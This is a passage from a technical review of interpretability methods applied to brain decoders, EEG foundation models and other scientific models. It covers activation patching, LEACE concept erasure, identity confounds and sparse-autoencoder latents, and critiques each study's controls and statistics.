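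Noise is unlikely to explain everything. When vocalised activations went into mimed sentences, 94% of recurrent units had a positive average effect. But these units may not carry anything specific to vocalised speech. Patching a set S of recurrent units changes the spectrogram at time t by

Σᵢ∈S wᵢ · [a_donor(t, i) − a_target(t, i)],

where wᵢ holds the head's 80 weights for unit i. Patching half the units therefore gives something like a blend of two predictions for the same sentence. If each prediction has a correlation of 0.60 with the target and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.73. Replacing all the units brings the score back to 0.60. The correlation would rise and then fall even if every unit were equally useful.

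Researchers could test this with VocalMind, because its participant produced each sentence twice in each mode. They could patch activations from one mimed take of a sentence into the other. If this helped about as much as patching from a vocalised take, the gain would probably come from averaging two recordings. Patching from a different sentence would show how much of the gain comes from patterns common to all speech.

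Maghsoudi and colleagues don't state whether they kept both takes of a sentence in the same fold. If they didn't, the decoder could have learned a sentence's spectrogram from one take during training and needed only to recognise the sentence when tested on the other.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used a stricter procedure on GPT-2, choosing five attention heads based on half the examples from a copying task and testing them on the other half. Removing each head separately lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. None of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an effect as the chosen set. However, a larger run gave little evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.274), so their effect may partly reflect general disruption. *What Do EEG Foundation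 Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) also uses a separate test set for its causal experiments.

### Are the same units useful for different donors?

Maghsoudi and colleagues also compared the most useful units for two donor modes that shared a target. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the recurrent layer, the overlap was about five to eight times chance and settled around 0.3 to 0.4. In the convolution, it was at or below chance. They conclude that the early stage of the decoder processes the modes differently, while the later stage uses some of the same units for both.

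For example, if two sets of 50 recurrent units have 26 in common, the index is 26/74, or 0.35. Two random sets of 50 would have about five in common, for an index of 0.05.

This is a large difference, but random sets are a weak comparison. A unit with large weights in the head can have a large effect whichever donor supplies its activations. Both rankings also use the same target recordings, so if a unit works poorly on those recordings, almost any replacement may improve the output. Either problem could make the rankings overlap even if the decoder did not represent the modes similarly. Drawing the random sets from units with similar weights would address the first problem, and using donors from other sentences would help with the second.

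The researchers also identified the unit that helped most for each recording. When they patched vocalised activations into mimed sentences, only 69 different recurrent units helped most in at least one of the 200 recordings, and the five most frequent accounted for 35% of the recordings. The February study reports the same figures, so the September result is not an independent confirmation.

The February study also lists between 96 and 120 different top units in the convolution, depending on the pair of modes. The convolution has only 64 channels, so the researchers must have counted units from separately trained cross-validation decoders separately. This makes sense because channel 17 may have different functions in different decoders. But if the overlap analysis also counted units this way, drawing its random sets from only 64 channels would make the chance level too high and could hide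 real overlap in the convolution.

### Why vocalised speech might be the best donor

Maghsoudi and colleagues attribute differences between paired runs to the mode of speech, because both runs use the same sentence, but the timing may differ too. They replace each activation with the donor's at the same time step and describe no procedure for aligning the recordings. Vocalised speech can be matched to its audio, but imagined speech has no outward sign of when each syllable begins. A vocalised donor might therefore help simply by putting sounds at the right times.

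The February study offers some evidence that timing matters. Stretching and compressing the predictions in time to fit the target raised the average correlation per sentence from 0.75 to 0.82 for vocalised speech and from 0.62 to 0.79 for mimed speech. Such stretching improves almost any score, but it also narrowed the gap between the two modes from 0.13 to 0.03.

Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest that vocalised speech helps because participants hear their own voice, which adds acoustic information to the neural response. The voice can also contaminate the recording directly. *A supervised data-driven spatial filter denoising method for speech artifacts* describes an artefact in intracranial recordings that follows the pitch of the speaker's voice. A decoder could reconstruct vocalised speech from this artefact rather than from brain activity.

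The VocalMind preprocessing filters out most activity above 100 Hz. This should reduce the artefact for most voices, but a low male voice can have a pitch below 100 Hz. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* describes a more direct check that compares the recording with the sound at matching frequencies. That check found one channel that was probably contaminated on three recording days. Researchers could run it on VocalMind before interpreting the advantage of vocalised donors.

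A higher correlation also may not mean that the words are easier to recognise. All speech has pauses and more energy in some frequency bands than others, so even an average spectrogram will resemble the target to some extent. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved evaluation of waveform reconstruction in speech decoding*, found that correlation depends heavily on the length of the audio. With long windows, one dataset's reconstructions scored higher than another's, even though listeners had rated the second dataset's as better.

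Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma tested whether the reconstructed sound energy over time could identify the correct sentence. On a scale where 0 is chance, a neural network trained and tested on vocalised speech scored 0.59. Networks trained on mimed or imagined speech scored 0.04 to 0.14 across the three modes (vocalised, mimed and imagined). Running the same test after each patch would show whether the donor activations help the decoder produce the right sentence or just more speech-like sound.

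### One participant and little other work

Maghsoudi and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one participant and one type of decoder. Repeating the analysis on more sentences could make this person's estimates more precise, but would not show whether they apply to anyone else. Another patient's electrodes might cover different areas, and a decoder trained on those recordings might combine the modes differently.

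The two studies appear to be the only published patching experiments on a brain decoder. The closest related work removes latents from POYO+ or erases properties from the activations of EEG models, but does not trace how one part of the network affects another. *Building Interpretable, Trust-worthy Systems for Neural Signal Decoding* (Hua Xu, 2026) is a research plan to connect circuits in artificial networks with biological dynamics, and has no results yet.

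The public dataset for *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* could provide a second test. It includes recordings of a participant attempting to speak aloud, attempting to mime and imagining speech. Researchers could use VocalMind to choose the ranking method, the number of units to patch and the controls, then apply the same procedure to these recordings. The individual units would differ, but if small groups of units carry information between modes, patching groups chosen on some of the new sentences should improve decoding of the rest by more than the controls do.

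## What EEG models encode and what they use: erasure tests

Concept erasure needs only a measurement of some property of each clip, such as its alpha power, whereas activation patching needs a second recording to supply the replacement activations. To erase a property, researchers find the directions in the activations that vary with it, remove them and run the rest of the network. If performance falls more than it does after removing random directions, the network probably depended on something in the erased directions, though it is harder to establish that it depended on the named property.

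### Removing a direction

Let h be an activation, z the numbers that describe the property, and μ and μ_z their averages. The cross-covariance matrix, the average of (h − μ)(z − μ_z)ᵀ, shows how each number in the activation rises and falls with each number in z. A singular value decomposition turns this matrix into a set of perpendicular directions. If U holds those directions as its columns, the edited activation is

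h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ).

This sets the activation to its average along the chosen directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* uses this simplified version. The full method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), first rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in every direction. Its formula is

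h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) ŨŨᵀ Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Ũ holds the directions found after rescaling. If researchers keep all the directions, both versions stop a linear probe from predicting the property better than a constant guess would. LEACE does so with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

Even a perfect erasure can damage other information. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ for alpha power and h₂ for the slope of the EEG's background spectrum. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and later layers use only h₂. Erasing alpha with LEACE gives (0, h₂ − 0.6h₁), so h₂ keeps only 64% of its variance. The model may become less accurate even though it never used alpha. The simplified version changes the activation more (an average squared change of 1.53 instead of 1.36) and leaves h₂ with only 35% of its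 variance.

### Sixty-three features in three models

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* audits LaBraM, CBraMod and CSBrain on five clinical tasks: detecting depression, detecting mental arithmetic (which the paper treats as stress), staging sleep, detecting seizures and classifying seizure-related events. It uses 63 standard hand-designed features, such as power in each frequency band, irregularity of the signal and correlations between electrodes. This gives 945 combinations of model, task and feature.

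For each combination of feature, model and task, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the feature from each layer, then erased the feature at the layer where the probe did best on validation data. The models encoded the feature in 847 combinations (89.6%) and also met the paper's criteria for using it in 648 (68.6%). Fifty of the 63 features met those criteria in all three models on at least two tasks.

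The threshold for counting a feature as encoded was low, since a probe had to explain only 4% of the feature's variance and beat probes for shuffled or random targets by one percentage point. Spectral features passed easily, with a median R² between 0.7 and 0.85. But the probes received activations averaged over electrodes and time, which Širca and colleagues found can hide information, so some features that appeared to be missing may have been lost in the averaging.

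A feature counted as used if erasing it reliably lowered test performance, and by more than erasing a random set of directions did. But erasing random directions usually changes the activations much less. Most features in the audit have six numbers per clip, so erasing one removes up to six of the activation's 200 dimensions. Six random directions contain 3% of the variance on average, while the activations tend to vary a lot along directions that vary with a feature. Cao and colleagues found the same problem of unequal edit sizes with EEG filters.

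Erasing a shuffled version of the feature would probably be a fairer control, because chance covariances also tend to follow high-variance directions. The researchers ran this control but did not consider its result when deciding whether a feature counted as used. They also calculated uncertainty by resampling clips instead of people, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

When LaBraM classified seizure-related events, the effect of erasure looked more like general damage than the loss of a particular feature. Erasing any one of at least five features, including variation in slow waves and the coupling of slow and fast rhythms, lowered its score from 0.700 to about 0.17. With three classes, that is roughly what a model scores by giving every clip the same answer. It seems unlikely that each feature separately accounts for everything LaBraM can do on this task.

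The feature names can also mislead, because the list includes both the signal's variance and its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The researchers grouped strongly correlated features within each family and counted only the largest effect in each group. This avoids double counting but doesn't show which feature in a group mattered.

Other features are narrower than their names suggest. Zare (2026), in *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations*, notes that the audit's measure of correlations over time covers only 0.08 to 2.56 seconds. Zare looked for correlations in alpha-rhythm strength over 2 to 24 seconds and could not decode them reliably in both patient groups from any of five models.

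### Band power recovers just as much

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the features that each model appeared to use. They measured how much of the model's advantage over random features it recovered:

recovered share = (score with used features − score with random features) / (model's score − score with random features).

For CSBrain on sleep staging, this is (0.741 − 0.191) / (0.792 − 0.191), or about 92%. The average over all models and tasks was 79.3%, with values ranging from 99% for depression to 56% for mental arithmetic.

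The paper also gives scores for a classifier that used only the power in five frequency bands. Putting those scores into the same formula gives the last column:

| Task | Recovered by features the model appeared to use | Recovered by band power alone |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 99% | 98% |
| Sleep staging | 94% | 80% |
| Seizure detection | 81% | 91% |
| Seizure-related events | 66% | 83% |
| Mental arithmetic | 56% | 57% |
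| Average | 79% | 82% |

Band power did slightly better on average, although it wasn't chosen by looking inside a model. Overfitting probably explains part of this, since the task on seizure-related events had only 109 training clips and the longer feature lists produced hundreds of inputs. Still, recovering most of a model's advantage is only weak evidence that the erasure tests picked the right features. The formula also measures what a separate classifier can do, and the model might reach the same score using different information.

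On mental arithmetic, CBraMod scored 0.884, while a linear classifier built from the features it uses scored 0.723. The gap may arise because the model also uses patterns outside the feature list, or combinations of features that a linear classifier can't form.

### Erasing the person

*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* examines how much activations depend on whose EEG was recorded. It begins with a dataset of self-reported stress in 17 students. An earlier evaluation reported 90% balanced accuracy when the same students appeared in the training and test data. When the test students were not in the training data, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE scored between 43% and 50%, no better than chance.

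Even with this separation, a model can rely on personal traits that happen to go with the label. To measure how strongly the activations reflect identity, the researchers calculated

identity share = Σₚ nₚ‖h̄ₚ − h̄‖² / Σᵢ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²,

where nₚ is the number of clips from person p, h̄ₚ is that person's average activation and h̄ is the overall average. Random numbers would give about (number of people − 1) / (number of clips − 1). For 36 people and 1,707 clips of rest and mental arithmetic, this is 2.05%. LaBraM's identity share was 26.8%, or 13 times as much.

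Across three models and four datasets, identity accounted for 13 to 89 times the variance expected by chance. These ratios depend heavily on the amount of data. The highest came from CBraMod on an Alzheimer's dataset, where identity accounted for 58.8% of the variance. That share was about twice the one on mental arithmetic, but the ratio was six times as high because the Alzheimer's dataset had many more clips. The Alzheimer's dataset also had only one recording per person, so the effect of a stable trait can't be separated from the effect of electrode placement that day.

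Fine-tuning increased the identity share by 10 to 63 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in all six combinations where earlier research had established an EEG marker for the label. In the other six, it changed by −1.9 to 0.8 points.

The researchers then used full LEACE to erase identity from the final activations, leaving everyone with the same average activation. A linear probe could no longer identify people better than chance. The erasure raised the accuracy of a newly trained classifier for mental arithmetic by 12.0 points for LaBraM, 6.0 for CBraMod and 7.4 for REVE. For sleep deprivation, where the models started close to chance, the gains were 1.9, 0.9 and 7.4 points.

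This test works only when the label changes within a person. In the Alzheimer's dataset, each person's diagnosis stays the same, so erasing identity also erases the diagnosis.

Erasing identity also helped in three other datasets with established markers, by 4.2 to 26.7 points. In two datasets without an established marker, five of the six changes were negative, and the largest drop was 18.4 points. The paper reports p = 0.00024 because all 12 changes were positive in the datasets with markers. But the three models were tested on the same people in each dataset, so their results are not independent. Counting each dataset once, four positive results out of four would give p = 0.06.

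The gains may also depend on the experiment's design, because the researchers appear to have fitted the eraser to everyone's recordings, including those in the test data. Each person contributed one recording at rest and one during arithmetic, so giving everyone the same average places each person's two recordings on opposite sides of a common centre, which makes them easier to classify. A clinic with a single recording from a new patient couldn't make this adjustment.

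LEACE also removes only linear information. After erasure, a small neural network could still identify people in the sleep-deprivation data from REVE's activations with 56% accuracy, compared with about 3% by chance. For LaBraM and CBraMod, the same kind of network never exceeded 7% accuracy on any dataset.

### The background spectrum as a fingerprint

EEG power falls as frequency f rises, roughly in proportion to 1/f^χ, with rhythms such as alpha appearing as peaks above this background. The steepness χ and the overall height of the background differ between people and are fairly stable over time. To test whether the models recognise people by this background, *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* fitted it for each electrode and divided it out of the signal, leaving the timing of each wave unchanged.

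Flattening the whole spectrum lowered the accuracy of identity probes by 9 to 19 points in LaBraM and CBraMod, but by no more than 1.2 points in REVE. Removing the rhythmic peaks instead changed accuracy by less than half a point in every model, which shows that the editing procedure does little harm by itself. But flattening is a much larger edit than removing a few peaks, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of edit size.

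The background is also only part of what identifies a person. On the mental arithmetic data, the accuracy of LaBraM's identity probe fell from 88% to 69%, which is still far above chance when choosing among 36 people.

Zare provides separate evidence that CBraMod encodes the steepness of the background. A linear readout predicted this steepness from CBraMod and BIOT, another EEG model, in both Korean and Latin American patients, with R² between 0.46 and 0.76.

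### When features and identity share directions

Both erasure studies appear to use the same mental arithmetic recordings, since each has 1,707 clips. In CBraMod, 47 of the 63 features counted as used because erasing them lowered performance, while erasing information about people's identity raised it by 6 points. These results are compatible because the studies tested performance differently. In the feature audit, the rest of the model stayed fixed and ran on a damaged activation. In the identity study, the researchers trained a new classifier after the erasure, and it could benefit from the removal of irrelevant differences between people.

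The erased directions may also overlap. A steeper background means more slow activity relative to fast activity, which changes many of the audit's spectral features. Erasing the ratio of theta to alpha power, for example, probably removes some information about identity too. The audit doesn't report how well a probe could still identify people after each erasure, so we can't attribute a drop in performance to the named feature alone.

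The risk is greatest for depression, because each person's diagnosis stays the same throughout the dataset. Any feature that separates patients from controls therefore also helps tell people apart. As with age and abnormality in the steering experiments, a biological connection and a coincidence in the sample can look the same inside the model.

When the label varies within a person, researchers could subtract each person's average from both the feature and the activations before finding the directions to erase, so that they target changes in the feature over time rather than stable differences between people. To separate a feature from the other 62, they could first remove the part of it that the others predict linearly, then erase only what remains. Neither step solves the problem for a fixed diagnosis. For depression, recordings of the same patients before and after recovery could help.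 Patients rarely recover from dementia, so researchers studying it need independent evidence that the feature reflects the disease.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between a component's causal relevance and its causal role. They don't discuss EEG models, but the distinction applies to erasure tests. A component is relevant if changing it affects the output, and its role is the operation it performs. Erasing components with different roles can cause the same drop in performance. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage caused only a temporary problem. The sudden loss had disturbed other circuits, which could recover with time.

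An erased activation may similarly disrupt later layers because they have never received anything like it. Retraining those layers after the erasure would be a useful comparison. If accuracy recovered, the task wouldn't require the erased information, although the original model might still have used it.

To test what role a feature plays, researchers would need to predict something more specific than a drop in accuracy. Suppose CBraMod uses the ratio of theta to alpha power to detect when someone is falling asleep. Gradually increasing the encoded ratio should then shift its predictions from wakefulness to light sleep, and an equally large edit in another direction should not have the same effect.

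### Does the model have an advantage to explain?

An erasure test is most informative about pretraining if the model does better than simpler methods and better than an untrained copy of itself. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested five frozen EEG models on five benchmark tasks and a Korean dementia dataset. The controls compared some of the models with stronger hand-made features and with copies that had random weights. Others shuffled the labels or adapted a model using wrong labels. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

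| Model and task | Pretrained | Random weights | Best hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVE, seizures | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| REVE, Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| BIOT, Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.671 |
| BIOT, Alzheimer's or healthy | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| REVE, Korean dementia dataset | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.736 |

Pretraining clearly seems to help REVE detect seizures. Shuffling the labels reduced its score to 0.502, so the classifier was not succeeding only because it had many inputs. REVE's lead over hand-made features is less certain, at 5.4 points with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. The hand-made features also came from recordings that Zare had rescaled clip by clip, which removed absolute amplitude, and that may be a useful sign of a seizure.

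BIOT scored 0.836 at separating people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, but an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.835. The comparison matters because a network can pass on useful properties of the signal without having learned anything about EEG.

In the Korean dataset, all five pretrained models did worse than hand-made features, and REVE did worse than its untrained copy. The units of the input may explain this. Zare reports that the frozen models received these recordings in volts, while adapted versions received them in microvolts. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, REVE, LaBraM and CBraMod all receive microvolts. The inputs in Zare's test may have been a million times too small for these models. Repeating the test with the correct units would show how much of the poor result comes from the change of hospital and population.

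The test with wrong labels is also hard to interpret, because the correct-label and scrambled-label versions followed different training schedules. Zare adapted REVE on labelled Western recordings, then tested it on a two-class version of the Korean task. REVE scored 0.8397 after adaptation with correct labels and 0.8392 after adaptation with scrambled ones, which gives no sign that the correct labels helped.

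Zare also found that a linear classifier could perfectly separate the Korean recordings from those in a Greek dementia dataset, using activations from any of the five models. The datasets differed in hospital, equipment, patients and preprocessing, so the result doesn't show that the models encode nationality or geography. But if a study took its patients from one dataset and its healthy people from the other, a classifier could score perfectly without detecting any disease.

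No task met all of Zare's conditions for crediting a model's advantage to what it learned in pretraining. Zare wrote those conditions after the analyses, so they are a proposal for future studies.

The same controls would strengthen the erasure tests. Untrained REVE scores 0.691 on seizures, so erasure could still lower its score. Researchers could erase alpha power from the trained and untrained versions, with edits of equal size. If both lost the same amount of accuracy, researchers could infer little from the drop about what REVE had learned from 60,000 hours of EEG.

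## What the same tools found in other non-language models

Latents and erased features in an EEG model are hard to check because nobody has a list of what a good EEG model should contain. Researchers in some other fields can test their interpretations against better references outside the model. Biologists have catalogued the functions of proteins and genes for decades, physicists can simulate an event and know exactly what caused it, and anyone can see whether part of a photograph shows an aeroplane's landing gear.

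### Recovering known concepts

ESM-2 is a protein language model that learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the rest of the chain. Simon and Zou trained SAEs on it in *InterPLM* (2025) and found thousands of latents that matched annotated binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. ESM-2 never received these annotations, so the matches are evidence from outside the model, but they are not fully independent because curators infer many annotations from similarities between sequences, which the model also learns from.

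Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, studied ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. It passes ESM-2's activations through a folding trunk of 48 blocks. The trunk keeps 1,024 numbers for each amino acid and another 128 for each pair of amino acids. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on both kinds of activation at five depths, with 16 latents active at a time. To measure what the trunk adds, they trained probes on ESM-2's final activations, then added the trunk's latents. The table gives AUROC:

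| Property | ESM-2 alone | With the trunk's latents |
|---|---|---|
| Two amino acids are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Two paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| An amino acid is part of an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| An amino acid is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Shuffled trunk latents changed the scores by at most about 0.01. The trunk therefore seems to compute how amino acids relate to one another, while most information about single amino acids comes from ESM-2. The result is well controlled, but it is stronger evidence about the trunk than about the SAEs, because a probe on the trunk's raw activations would probably have shown a similar gain.

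Single-cell models take as input which genes are active in a cell. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT. For each latent, the study tested whether the 20 genes that activated it most shared an entry in any of five databases more often than expected by chance. This was true of 52% of Geneformer's 82,525 latents and 31% of scGPT's 24,527. For example, one Geneformer latent was most active on genes involved in cell division.

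The paper concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, but this total sums over 18 layers and depends on the chosen dictionary size, four times the width of each layer. The paper also reports that singular value decomposition (SVD) misses 99.8% of the latents. However, it compared about 4,600 latents per layer with only 50 SVD directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.7 as a match. If the latents were perpendicular, each SVD direction could match at most two of them, so at least 98% would have gone unmatched whatever the model had learned.

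As a harder test, Kendiukhov used recordings of cells in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time. Of 100 such changes, 92 significantly altered at least one Geneformer latent. Forty-eight of the genes control other genes and have known targets listed in a database. The altered latents matched those targets for only three of these 48 genes. Retraining the SAEs on cells from more tissues raised this to five, but none of the original three was among them. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together, but little about which gene controls which.

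The true rate could be higher, because the database lists only a fraction of real targets and the test used 20 cells per gene. Still, very few of Geneformer's latents responded as expected when the biology changed, even though over half matched a database entry. A latent can therefore have a sensible biological name without reflecting the mechanism the name suggests.

People can recognise features in image models by eye, without a database. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to recognise 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature stage divides each picture into 49 patches, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on these patches. Some latents were easy to recognise, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

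The pictures also showed problems that a short label would have hidden. One landing-gear latent was active only on Boeing 737s, and sometimes on their engines. Another was active near the wings and engines, but only on Boeing 747s. These latents may identify the type of aircraft rather than the part. Sharma chose the eight latents for closer study partly because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show how interpretable a typical latent is.

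### Comparing models with dictionaries of the same size

A larger dictionary gives researchers more chances to find a latent that matches a diagnosis, so comparing models can be misleading if their dictionaries differ in size. *ECG-InterpBench* avoids this problem when comparing six models of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It uses 450 SAEs, covering five depths, five dictionary sizes and three random seeds for each model. All six models have activations of 768 numbers, and every SAE in the main comparison keeps an average of 96 latents active.

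For each of 49 properties of the ECG waveform, such as heart rate, the benchmark selects the latent that correlates most strongly with it on training recordings, then tests that latent on new patients. HuBERT-ECG's activations were the easiest to reconstruct, but its latents ranked fifth out of six on this test, while ECG-JEPA's ranked first. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 100,000 ECGs from a different collection, HuBERT-ECG again led on reconstruction and ECG-JEPA on single latents. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to which model has the most readable latents.

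The latents were not very repeatable across seeds. In the second collection, the best one-to-one matching between seeds gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38 between dictionary directions. The subspaces covered by the most active latents overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78, while two random subspaces of 256 directions would overlap by about 0.33 here on the usual definition. As in GPT-2, different training runs seem to find similar subspaces but divide them differently.

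In all six models, the best single raw dimension tracked most of these properties better than the best of 6,144 dictionary latents. The average correlations were 0.30 to 0.42 for raw dimensions and 0.27 to 0.34 for latents. The latents still beat random directions, which reached 0.19 to 0.29.

*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about CSFM, one of the same models. The best latents identified diagnoses with an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best raw dimensions. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the difference probably comes from the methods. The *CADENCE* study used each latent's highest value in the recording, which suits brief events such as an early heartbeat. It also appears to have picked the best of 8,192 latents using the test recordings, whereas the benchmark used training data to choose.

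Duan and colleagues tested the *CADENCE* dictionary, without retraining it, on a separate collection of ECGs labelled by cardiologists. They found many of the same heart conditions and could predict diagnoses about as accurately as before. This is good evidence that the latents carry medical information beyond the original dataset, but it doesn't show that they are better than raw dimensions.

### Finding artefacts

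The clearest artefact comes from the disease-history model that Antal and colleagues trained on records from 502,383 people. One latent was active almost entirely on diagnoses dated 1 July. About 99% of its activation came from self-reported diagnoses, and the pattern was consistent with the database filling in 1 July when the exact date was missing. The model never received the source of each diagnosis, so the link to self-reports is independent evidence for this interpretation.

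Editing the records confirmed what activates the latent. When the researchers moved 1 July diagnoses to 15 June, the latent became inactive every time. When they moved other diagnoses to 1 July, it became active in 90.6% of cases. The same method supported the interpretation of another latent as representing appendicitis in young people, since that latent stopped activating when they changed the patients' ages to 60.

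Artefacts may be easier to confirm than new biology, because institutions often document how they collected the data. An EEG study could compare every latent with the hospital, amplifier, cap and recording date, even if those details were not inputs to the model.

Single-cell data have a similar problem, because laboratories process cells in batches and differences between batches can look like differences between cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* describes latents for biological and technical signals in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. Editing the latents reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal.

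This method needs to be compared with simpler ones. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* found that dedicated tools such as Harmony removed batch effects better than single-cell foundation models used without fine-tuning. An edited foundation model could therefore improve on the original and still do worse than Harmony. Likewise, anyone who edits an EEG model to remove the effect of a hospital should compare the result with ordinary normalisation of the recordings.

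### Proposing something new

Latents that match no existing label could be discoveries, but simulation results are a reason for some caution. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) generated artificial gene counts from known hidden variables. The SAE's latents almost perfectly recovered the counts and the variables that directly produced them, but no single latent represented the original variables from which those were derived. Principal component analysis and two other standard methods recovered the variables about as well.

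Schuster then studied a model of human bone marrow cells. In one type of immune cell, high activation of a particular latent coincided with gene activity linked to ageing. The DNA in those cells was also packed more tightly, another sign of ageing. This suggests that the latent marks older cells. However, the high-activation group had only 35 cells, compared with 3,483 in the low-activation group. The model was probably also trained on the DNA-packing data, so that measurement may not be an independent check. Cells of known age from new donors would provide a better test.

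Liu and colleagues used a latent to predict disulfide bonds, which link pairs of the amino acid cysteine. In 201 proteins with no functional annotations, the latent flagged 1,121 cysteines as bonded. In the predicted protein structures, 594 of these had a possible partner close enough to form a bond. But the structures came from ESMFold itself, so the latent and the prediction could share a mistake. Experimentally measured structures would be a much better reference. It would also help to know how many unflagged cysteines had a partner nearby.

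Antal and colleagues used genetic data as a more independent test, since the model had received none. One of their latents was active almost only on psoriasis diagnoses, and its activation was associated with genetic variants near HLA-C, a region known to affect the risk of psoriasis. Any accurate list of people with psoriasis should show much the same association, so, as the researchers note, this result supports the label "psoriasis" but does not show that the latent represents a new subtype.

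### The same latent in two output heads

PolarBERT reads data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records faint flashes of light from particles called neutrinos. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers, and an output head uses these to predict the direction the neutrino came from. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries. Replacing the summaries with the SAE's reconstructions changed the predicted direction by only 0.65 degrees on average. Replacing every summary with the average summary changed it by 56 degrees.

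Most latents matched none of the concepts the researchers tested, but one was active on bright events with little sign of noise. It separated these from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC fell to 0.79 when the researchers matched the events on brightness, number of light pulses and direction. They trained the SAE four times and found a similar latent each time, although one of the four did not pass every test.

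The direction head barely used this latent. Setting it to zero raised the average error by 0.03 degrees, compared with 0.02 degrees for unrelated latents that were active equally often. Removing a family of 194 latents associated with clean events also had almost no effect.

The researchers then trained a second head on the same frozen summaries to predict how large the direction error would be. Its target was

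log(1 + error in degrees).

The same latent was important to this head's output, though irrelevant to another. Setting it to zero raised this head's output by 0.31 on average, which multiplies 1 + error by about 1.36, so a predicted error of 10 degrees would become 14.

EEG foundation models also feed several output heads. A latent that encodes age might have no effect on sleep staging but a large effect on a dementia classifier trained later. Researchers should therefore test again whether a latent affects the output whenever they attach a new head.

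The second head's error predictions helped identify the more accurate direction estimates. The median direction error was 51.3 degrees across all the test events, but only 3.2 degrees for the 20% with the lowest predicted errors. For the brightest 20%, it was 20.2 degrees. A simple linear head worked as well as the larger one, and neither needed the SAE. The SAE revealed information that the direction head did not use. All the events were simulated, so the researchers knew the true directions, but the results still need testing on real recordings.

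### Edits that change the output

One other PolarBERT latent did affect the direction head. Its average activation rose with brightness, but it could not reliably distinguish bright events from dim ones. Setting it to zero increased the error by 15.0 degrees for bright events and 10.9 degrees for dim ones. Increasing it above its normal value also made the predictions worse. The head seems to work properly only when this latent stays near its usual value. If the head were using it to measure brightness, one might expect the two changes to have opposite effects. An erasure test on an EEG model could find a large effect for the same reason, so it helps to test both lower and higher activations.

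In Geneformer, Kendiukhov removed 50 latents one at a time and compared the effects on different genes. The typical latent affected genes in its own category 2.36 times as much as other genes. Some of this difference is automatic, because each latent was named after the genes on which it was most active, and removing it has no direct effect where it was inactive. The same test in scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, which is no sign of a specific effect. However, that test used one placeholder value for every gene's activity, which probably weakened it.

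*ECG-InterpBench* provides better evidence that latents can be useful for editing, even when they are worse than raw dimensions at detecting something. The researchers changed either latents or raw dimensions until a chosen measurement moved by the same amount, then checked how much unrelated measurements changed. Editing latents changed unrelated measurements less in all five models that qualified for the test. In ECG-JEPA, the ratio of side effects to the intended effect was 0.69 with latents and 1.44 with raw dimensions. Only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each model, so this result doesn't apply to everything the models encode.

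Antal and colleagues found that adding the direction of an asthma latent made their model more likely to predict asthma, but it also raised the asthma score at points in the history where the patient had received a different diagnosis. Researchers who steer a brain decoder should therefore test recordings where the intended output would be wrong, as well as those where it would be right.

### Circuits in images, chess and proteins

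Some of the first circuits described in detail were in the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons that respond to curves at different angles and traced how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler line detectors. Researchers could draw a curve at any angle and predict which neurons should respond. Cammarata and colleagues also wrote the weights of a similar circuit by hand and tested it inside the network.

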